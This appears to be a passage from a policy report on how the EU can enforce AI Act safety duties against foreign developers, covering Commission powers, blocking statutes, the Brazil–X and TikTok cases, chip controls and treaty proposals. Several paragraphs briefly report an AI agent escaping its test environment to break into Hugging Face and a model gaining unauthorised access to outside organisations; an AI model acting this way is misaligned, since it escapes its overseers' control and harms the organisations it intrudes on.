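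The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, so a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and kept it for its own use would have very few duties under it. But the Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights.

### What the Commission can do

| Article | Power over model developers | Weakness against an uncooperative developer |
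|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | No right to search for them |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its programming interface, other technical tools or source code | The developer has to open the access |
| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The request goes to the developer |
| 101 | Fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses any of the above, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mentions periodic penalties but never says when the Commission may impose them |

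The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left these powers unchanged and gave the AI Office stronger ones over AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when one company makes both the system and the model inside it. The AI Office can enter the company's premises, copy its records and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal. It also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which under a 2019 EU regulation include ordering internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk.

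The right to enter covers only premises in the EU, in line with the *Lotus* rule against exercising power on another state's territory. The new powers enforce the Act's rules for products, which so far are mostly bans on certain uses and duties to label AI content. Under this text, the AI Office could search a developer's Dublin office over unlabelled images, but not over a failure to assess whether its model helps people build weapons.

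### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name them. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

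Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request" as long as any answer it does give is true. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction and says that the developer "shall supply" the information. Because of the title, a company that ignored the letters could argue that they were voluntary.

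Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to both companies. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

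Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The obvious reason for doubt is that the Act excludes testing before release, and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. Whether the exclusion applies depends partly on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU.

The Commission's questions have since become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. None of these accounts mentions a developer refusing to answer, so the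 Commission has not yet met the kind of resistance that Ofcom met from 4chan.

### The duties one at a time

Only a law that forbids compliance or disclosure can stop a willing developer from performing a safety duty. The GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act forbid neither, so an American developer that obeyed the AI Act would face no penalty at home, and b·B in the cost model would stay at zero. China already has such laws in Decree 835 and Article 36 of its Data Security Law, which limits sending data abroad.

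#### Publishing a safety framework

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI Act does not require one by name. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, developers of systemic-risk models agree to write a framework, give it to the AI Office and publish a summary where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that don't sign can prove their compliance with the Act in another way.

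A home state could stop the duty to publish a safety policy only by forbidding developers to comply, and nothing in the earlier conflicts resembles such a ban. The closest precedent for the duty is DeepSeek's agreement to put warnings on its site for Italian users, which cost little and which Beijing did not resist. Once a policy is public, any regulator can read it and compare it with what the developer does.

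The framework's content is the harder problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still largely set their own criteria for what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that no rule requires them to disclose these criteria as their own decisions. A developer can therefore satisfy this duty with a document that commits it to almost nothing.

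#### Reporting incidents

A ban on disclosure could stop incident reports. The likeliest is China's Article 36, on which Nuctech relied against the Commission.

So far, vague drafting has caused more trouble for incident reporting than any home state has. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company may not meet this definition. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the Act may not have required one report that OpenAI filed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.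 The code of practice is clearer because it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

A blocking statute can stop the developer from disclosing an incident, but not victims in other countries. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on the models. But these sources can be slow, and they may miss an incident entirely inside the developer's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

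#### Handing over documents

Home states have blocked the duty to disclose information more often than any other, in cases from Ontario's paper companies in 1947 to Nuctech. The record suggests that a disclosure ban works when the regulator needs the home state's help, but fails when the company has a lot to lose in the regulating state, as an AI developer with European customers does.

The AI Office has an advantage that the Americans lacked in the uranium case, because the representative already holds a copy of the documentation in Brussels, where no foreign law can retrieve it. But a home state can intervene before the copy is sent. China, for example, could treat delivery to a representative as delivery to the Commission and require prior approval. The representative's file, which is kept for ten years, also contains only what the Act prescribes, and an investigator may want other evidence,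 such as internal emails about a test that went wrong.

The United States has no general law against giving business records to foreign regulators, but it could use export controls to block the transfer of the most sensitive material. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. A new rule of that kind could make it a crime to send weights to a European regulator without a licence.

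#### Admitting evaluators

Article 92 was drafted so that evaluators can test a model through its programming interface from an office in Brussels, which raises no question of foreign officials working on American soil. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. A team in San Francisco would need the consent of the US government as well as the developer's.

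The closest precedent is the dispute over access to Chinese audit files. Beijing allowed access only when Chinese companies faced delisting by a known date. The Commission has set no comparable deadline, and so far its dispute is with two companies.

If a developer refuses, the Commission can still test any model the public can use, by subscribing to a closed one or downloading an open one. Testing would reveal a good deal about a released model's abilities, much less about what it could do without its safeguards, and nothing about unreleased models. In their November letter, the campaigners similarly complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU cannot yet check claims about computing power or test results.

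#### Stopping training or release

The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU, and no US or Chinese law can force European shops, cloud companies or app stores to keep offering it. The developer's home state can only respond with tariffs or other retaliation. A developer may also withdraw or withhold a model before the Commission acts. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

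Even a successful withdrawal would leave Europeans exposed to downloaded copies and to attacks launched from abroad.

An order to stop training would be much harder to enforce. The Act gives no power to issue one, and American courts would be unlikely to enforce it. The uniform act that most US states use for foreign judgments covers only money judgments, so a judge would have only comity as a reason to halt work in an American data centre. A law refusing to recognise such orders would therefore change little.

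The EU could instead make access to its market depend on how a developer had trained its model, much as it once made airlines' landing rights depend on paying for emissions over the Atlantic. The Act already does this to a small extent, because the developer of a released systemic-risk model must also assess risks from its development. But foreign governments united against the airline charge, and a condition on training would give the United States and China a similar reason to unite.

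#### Paying a fine

The penal rule already protects a developer's money in America from foreign fines, so the GRANITE Act would change little. Whether the Commission can collect a fine depends on what the developer has in Europe. The EU's treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through the courts of every member state, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers.

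Two hypothetical developers show the difference. The first has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and would lose €3 billion of profit if it left the EU. Its maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the Commission has an 80% chance of collecting the fine and a 10% chance of shutting the developer out of the EU, the expected cost of refusing is €960 million + €300 million = €1,260 million. If compliance costs €100 million, the developer complies. It would still comply even if a law at home reduced the chance of collection to zero, because the expected loss from exclusion alone is €300 million.

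The second developer has a turnover of €200 million, no assets in Europe and €1 million of profit there. Its maximum fine is €15 million, since that is more than 3% of its turnover (€6 million). With a 2% chance of collection and a 50% chance of exclusion, refusing has an expected cost of €0.8 million. If compliance costs €3 million, it would refuse even without a blocking statute.

### Would the GRANITE Act cover AI safety rules?

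Byrne reads the word "expression" in the federal bill as including software development and "AI model development", but he cites no ruling on AI to support this reading. He counts the AI Act among recent defeats for free speech and expects the bill to let American technology firms operate under American law alone.

The bill covers the laws of a "foreign state", and the EU is not a state. But the bill takes its definition of that term from the 1976 immunity law, and the definition includes a state's agencies. In a 2014 case against the tobacco company RJR Nabisco, a federal appeals court held that the European Community, the EU's forerunner, counted as such an agency. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on another point. A developer could reasonably argue that the bill covers the AI Act.

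It would then have to show that the AI Act meets the bill's definition of a censorship law, which in practice means showing that the Act conflicts with the First Amendment.

#### Code as speech

Byrne's reading draws on court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish strong encryption software abroad. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

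These cases help most against an order to withdraw a model whose weights the developer has published, since Bernstein fought a ban on publication. But the courts relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights, although researchers do study them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Such a law has to serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital computer systems would have a good chance of passing that test.

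A developer could also argue that a model's answers are speech, though that question remains open. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, questioned whether that would hold if the platform left the choice to an AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's suicide, declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

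Most of the AI Act's safety duties regulate how a company works, rather than code or model answers. Examples include duties to guard weights against theft and to keep an agent inside its test environment. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that rules on commerce and conduct may incidentally burden speech.

#### Compelled disclosure

Developers have a better argument against duties to write things down. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against California in two such cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make websites assess the risk that children would see harmful material, even though the assessments would have gone to the attorney general on request, not to the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle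 categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A safety framework also requires a company to give opinions about risk, not just state facts.

In *Zauderer* (1985), however, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, and courts have since applied its reasoning to other commercial disclosures. The California laws failed because they made companies pass judgment on controversial speech by other people, whereas an incident report describes an event and a weapons test describes what a product can do.

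A closer American parallel is California's 2024 law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, much as the AI Act does. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing among other things that it compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

The AI Act is more open to challenge on harmful manipulation, one of four risks the code of practice asks developers to examine. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control over a model. Harmful manipulation concerns persuasion, which is close to the core of what the First Amendment protects. An order to make a model less persuasive on political subjects would be the easiest for a developer to challenge successfully.

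The bill's wording could extend such a victory to other duties. The bill protects against any order "enforcing a foreign censorship law", and its definition of that term refers to "any law". A court would have to decide whether that means the whole AI Act or only the article behind the order. If it means the whole Act, one provision that conflicts with the First Amendment would also protect a developer that had failed to secure its weights. The narrower reading is more likely, because the law must conflict with the First Amendment and a duty to secure weights does not.

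Byrne's claim is therefore plausible for duties to withdraw published weights, for rules on persuasion and perhaps for some written risk assessments. It is weak for security, incident reporting and access for technical tests. Even where he is right, an American judge's declaration would not affect a fine that the Commission can collect in Dublin.

### American duties that no foreign shield touches

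The blocking bills would not affect AI safety duties imposed by American states, which are not foreign states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

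These laws weaken the constitutional case against the matching European duties. The First Amendment binds American states as well as Congress, so a developer asking an American judge to treat the EU's safety framework requirement as censorship would need an argument that also threatened California's requirement. The laws also lower C, the cost of complying with the AI Act, because a developer that has written a framework for California can submit the same one to the EU.

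The federal government poses a different threat to state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them with a federal statute. If the courts struck them down or Congress overrode them, the European duty would be the only binding one left for many developers.

The three state laws overlap with the EU AI Act on safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits by private firms. None of them lets a regulator take a model off the market or test it with the access that Article 92 of the Act allows. American developers have no equivalent duties at home in these two areas, and the EU has to rely on control of access to its own market to enforce them.

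## Enforcement without the home state, and with it

Without help from abroad, a regulating state can still act against a foreign company within the state's own territory. It can order internet providers to block the company's service and app stores to remove it. It can also bar local cloud hosts and payment firms from dealing with the company, seize the company's local money and prosecute its local staff. In 2024 a Brazilian judge used several of these powers at once against X, which accepted his terms within six weeks.

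### Brazil's ban on X

On 8 January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost Brazil's presidential election, stormed government buildings in Brasília. Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on the Supreme Federal Court, ordered social networks to block accounts that had helped plan the attack. A 2014 Brazilian law makes a platform liable for its users' posts if it disobeys a court order to remove them. In April 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that he would restore accounts the court had blocked, and he later accused Moraes of undermining democracy. Critics also objected that Moraes had kept many of his orders secret.

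According to the opinion of Zanin (2024), a judge on the same court, Moraes ordered X to block a list of accounts on 7 August 2024 and repeated the order on 16 August with a larger daily fine. The next day X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires a foreign company to have such a representative. On 28 August the court gave X 24 hours to name a new one, and delivered the summons in a post on X.

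X did not name anyone. On 29 August Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He reasoned that the two formed a "de facto economic group" and were jointly liable for X's fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. Anyone who reached X through a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. He also told app stores to remove VPN apps, but suspended that part of the order the same day.

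Starlink, which provided internet access to Brazilians, at first refused to block X until the court released its money. It argued that Moraes had frozen its accounts without giving it a full chance to defend itself, as Correio Braziliense (2024) reported. On 2 September a panel of five judges upheld the ban, and a day later Starlink agreed to obey, according to Carvalho (2024), in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*. Moraes then moved 18.35 million reais from the frozen accounts to the treasury. Most of it, 11.1 million, came from Starlink and 7.3 million came from X, according to Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes*.

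X came back briefly on 18 September, when it began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, an American network company, and the providers' blocks stopped working. X called this an accident. Moraes fined it another 5 million reais, and Cloudflare reportedly separated X's traffic so that the providers could block it again.

By the end of September X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). On 4 October it told the court that it had paid its fines in full, but it had sent the 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million) to the wrong account. Moraes kept the ban in place until the money reached the right one, as JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports. X returned on 8 October, after more than five weeks offline.

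The fines were trivial for Musk, but the ban cut X off from its largest market in Latin America. It left 22 million users without access, according to the minutes of a Brazilian Senate hearing on its economic effects (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). More than a million Brazilians joined Bluesky, a rival network, in the first two days, so X risked losing users for good. Complying required less of X, which had only to block some accounts and appoint a representative. No American law forbade X to comply, and Washington did not respond to the Brazilian court with tariffs and sanctions until nine months after X had given in.

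The decision to freeze Starlink's money is the most disputed part of the case. SpaceX had investors who owned nothing in X, and the president of Brazil's lower house criticised the decision. Moraes's colleagues reportedly supported the ban but thought he had gone too far with Starlink. Without Starlink's accounts, however, the court could have collected only about 40% of what X then owed. A court could link the two companies more easily now that SpaceX owns X. In March 2026 Moraes closed the criminal investigation of Musk after the prosecutor-general found no evidence that X had been maliciously manipulated.

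### App stores, hosts and staff

The United States used intermediaries even more directly against TikTok. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. American app stores and hosting companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who could still reach the app through them. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was around $850 billion. Apple, Google and the cloud company Oracle had large American businesses at risk, and Beijing could do little to protect them.

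The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok went offline in the United States the next day. It returned within hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the ban. Apple and Google kept it out of their stores until February, when the Justice Department assured them they would not be penalised. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred its American business to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of less than a fifth.

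A regulator could put similar pressure on the companies that deliver an AI model to its users. Large cloud companies sell access to models from many developers and would lose little by dropping one of them. Payment firms could stop subscriptions, though that would not affect a free chatbot. A court order also needs a legal basis, which Italy's privacy regulator lacked when it wanted internet providers to block DeepSeek.

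Most of these intermediaries are American. If Congress barred American app stores and cloud companies from dropping an American developer at a foreign government's request, those companies would face the same choice Telekom faced over Iran. Neither current federal bill does this. A local subsidiary would probably still obey the local order, because its staff and revenue are there.

Acting against companies' founders and employees has had mixed results. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, at an airport near Paris. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed through the app, partly because Telegram had refused to answer police requests. A month later Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. Durov controlled the company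 and could change its policy. The threat to X's Brazilian representative, who had no such power, led the company to withdraw its staff, which left the court with less to act against.

### Where exclusion fails

A ban works badly against a model whose weights the developer has published. The files for DeepSeek's R1 fit on a single large disk, and people around the world copied them within days of the release in January 2025. A government can still ban local businesses from using such a model, which would stop most banks and hospitals but not criminals.

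Exclusion from the market also gives a regulator no leverage over a company without local customers, such as Clearview. The same would be true of an AI developer that sold only to American defence contractors or kept its best models for its own research.

Some harms reach a country regardless of its market rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for international regulation, gives the examples of fraudulent messages written by AI and biological agents designed with a model in one country and released in another. Removing ChatGPT from every European app store would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test.

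A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Brazilians lost a social network but could move to another. A country whose hospitals and software firms had built their systems on one developer's model would lose much more, and the developer would know it. As local businesses come to depend on the model, a threat to exclude it becomes less believable, so x, the chance of exclusion in the cost model, falls.

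### Two developers

Two hypothetical developers show how far these tools can go. Alder makes €12 billion a year in profit, €3 billion of it in the EU. Birch makes €4 billion, all of it from American customers, and has no staff or money in Europe. The EU wants both to report incidents, admit outside testers and delay the release of a dangerous new model by six months.

| Duty | Cost to Alder (€ million) | Cost to Birch (€ million) |
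|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Admit outside testers | 200 | 200 |
| Delay release by six months | 5,000 | 1,500 |

Suppose Alder faces a €1,200 million fine with an 80% chance of collection, and a 50% chance of losing its European profit for a year. Refusing has an expected cost of 960 + 1,500 = €2,460 million. Alder will report incidents and admit testers, but it will refuse to delay the release, which would cost roughly €5,000 million. Even if the fine and the one-year ban were certain, refusing would cost €4,200 million, still less than delaying. A two-year ban would persuade Alder to delay only if it thought the ban more than about 67% likely, because 960 + 0.67 × 6,000 is roughly 5,000.

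Birch would refuse even to file the reports, which cost €10 million, because refusing costs it nothing.

The delay is hard to enforce because Alder would bear its cost worldwide, while the EU can take away only the quarter of Alder's profit that comes from Europe. DeepSeek, by contrast, could meet its duty to warn Italian users by adding warnings for Italy alone. Many of the strongest proposals for AI safety, such as limits on training, resemble the delay.

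### Control of AI chips

A state can also withhold what a developer needs. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions also apply extraterritorially, because they cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Britain resisted a similar rule in 1982, when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British government used its new Protection of Trading Interests Act to order companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.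 The Dutch government, by contrast, added its own export licence requirements in 2023.

The United States has the most control over chips and is also the home state of most leading developers. The EU could try to put pressure on an American developer through ASML, by refusing to sell or service its machines. But that would affect TSMC first, then Nvidia, and only then the developer, and it would also damage European industry. Most other countries have no comparable leverage. Washington has not made safety rules a condition of chip exports. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

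Chips already sold keep working, and developers need fewer of them each year to build AI of a given ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation required falls threefold every year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes from this trend that, in the long run, widely available hardware will probably be enough to build AI far beyond human ability. Chip controls therefore provide time to put other measures in place.

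### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders

A treaty can make each home state responsible for its own companies. But companies in countries that stay out could carry on as before and take customers from companies bound by the treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addressed this problem by restricting trade with countries that had not joined.

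UNEP's *Article 4*, the text of these rules, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. A non-member could escape the bans if the members found that it was obeying the protocol's limits, so the bans penalized a country for its conduct rather than for declining to sign.

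South Korea shows how this worked. Its production of the chemicals was growing quickly and could soon have met its own needs. But its electronics industry, which used them as cleaning solvents, exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, much of it to members. The protocol raised the prospect of a ban on products made with the chemicals, even products that contained none of them. Korea joined in 1992, and OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) calls it perhaps the most important example of a country that the trade rules brought in.

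The trade rules alone were not enough for India and China, which made joining conditional on financial help. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and membership then rose quickly. The OECD could not separate the effect of the fund from that of the trade rules, but it observed that the rules became more powerful as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer places left to sell.

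A simple condition, original to this report, describes both effects. A country joins when

m × E + S > A

A country joins the treaty when mE + S > A, where E is what it earns from the exports the treaty affects, m is the share of that market inside the treaty, S is any payment for joining, and A is what it gains by staying out. If E is 100, A is 30 and there is no payment, the country joins once members make up more than 30% of its market. Its joining raises m for the next country. India and China exported few of the affected goods, so E was small and they would join only if paid. By 2009 every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

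The members found they could not carry out the threat that had worried Korean exporters. UNEP's *Decision V/17* records that in 1993, a year after Korea joined, they decided it was "not feasible" to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them. A customs officer cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. An AI treaty would face this problem constantly, because a drug, a contract or a piece of software carries no trace of the model that helped to produce it.

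### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them on its developers. Members would then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

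The standards might require a government to license developers that train models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the models themselves, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect companies and impose penalties, so no American laboratory would have to admit Chinese officials, as it would under reciprocal inspections. A country without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do so, but would still punish violations itself.

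To be certified, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law, which is the proposal's most unusual feature. Enforcing a treaty usually takes a new political decision each time someone breaks it, and every government would rather leave the cost to others. Under this proposal, the bans would apply automatically unless governments acted together to prevent them. Trager and colleagues accept that such a treaty would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

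Aviation offers a working precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign countries' safety regulators against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. Mexico strengthened its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The FAA did not have to fine any Mexican airlines. AI services would be harder to restrict this way, because an aircraft has to land, while a chatbot's answers cross the border as data that looks like any other. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to adapt.

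The proposal also needs governments to agree on what a safe developer does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments outside the two leading AI powers address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model, with a numerical threshold. The other jurisdictions' rules mostly depend on a written description or on the kind of content the model produces.

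### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Some recent drafts go much further than licensing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks developing superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, published the full text of a treaty to halt its development. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

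Each treaty member would have to stop prohibited work by its own companies. It would also have to help, or at least not impede, other members taking reasonable measures against such work in countries outside the treaty. A member that passed a blocking statute to protect a non-member's developer from those measures would therefore break the treaty. Non-members could not obtain AI chips from members, and a country that kept trying to build superintelligence would face sanctions and eventually efforts to disrupt its work.

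Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to join from the start because exclusion by all other countries would not be enough. They estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. They also want to restrict research, because better methods could otherwise, within a few years, allow a training run small enough to need no approval to match today's prohibited runs.

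The draft treaty faces serious objections. Its ban on research would restrict what scientists may study, and its surveillance powers could serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede both points. They also accept that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and many of the technology's benefits, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. Anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely will weigh these drawbacks differently. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty.

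Less restrictive designs rely on inspection or on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, whose auditors might eventually run tests inside data centres. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have chips report to an international office how much computation they perform, and would keep the best chips from countries that did not sign.

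A treaty that relies on home states fails if a home state leaves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing from a cap on training, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. He assumes that members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so their main reason to keep the agreement is that breaking it would damage their reputation.

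### Where diplomacy stands

None of the AI agreements governments have signed includes trade limits or inspectors. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities, but each member may choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet released. A member that failed to oversee its developers would face questions from the other members but no penalty.

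The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France published on 9 November 2026, is not binding. Its signers acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised shutdown mechanisms for AI systems and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

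Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the signers of a declaration on AI safety. They were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only two of the ten companies, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, have a home state that also signed. The United States did not sign, so the largest American developers made the commitment without their government.

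On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The Secretary-General can convene governments but cannot bind them, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the Security Council.

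### Three kinds of home state

The home state's attitude can matter more to a developer than anything the regulating state does. If the home state stands aside, as the United States has done over Clearview's European fines, Alder and Birch behave as before.

Suppose instead that the home state blocks compliance, as China did when it forbade anyone to help the European Commission obtain Nuctech's data. If Alder expects a €3,000 million penalty at home for obeying any European duty, even the incident reports would cost it €3,010 million, more than the €2,460 million cost of refusing. A blocking law with an expected penalty below about €2,260 million would leave Alder's choices unchanged. The law makes no difference to Birch, which was already refusing.

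Finally, suppose the home state has adopted the same duties and can shut down, for a year, a developer that ignores them. If the chance of a shutdown is 50%, refusing has an expected cost at home of €6,000 million for Alder and €2,000 million for Birch. Both amounts exceed the cost of the six-month delay.

| Home state | Alder, with European business | Birch, without any |
|---|---|---|
| Stands aside | Reports and admits testers, refuses the delay | Refuses everything |
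| Blocks | Refuses everything | Refuses everything |
| Enforces | Obeys all three | Obeys all three |

The last row applies only if the home state is willing to act. Leaving aside any European penalties, Alder accepts the delay only if the chance of a shutdown is above about 42%, and Birch only if it is above about 38%. A government that signs a treaty and then neglects it, as campaigners say several have done with the airlines' global carbon scheme, is in practice standing aside. The home states of leading developers have a strong reason to neglect a treaty, because they gain the most from the industry and would bear most of the cost of a delay.

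Home states also have a reason to enforce AI rules, which they mostly lacked in the antitrust and sanctions conflicts. Canada lost little when its uranium producers overcharged Americans, but a dangerous model can harm the country where it was built as easily as any other. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws to protect their own residents, and a developer that obeys them does much of what the EU wants.

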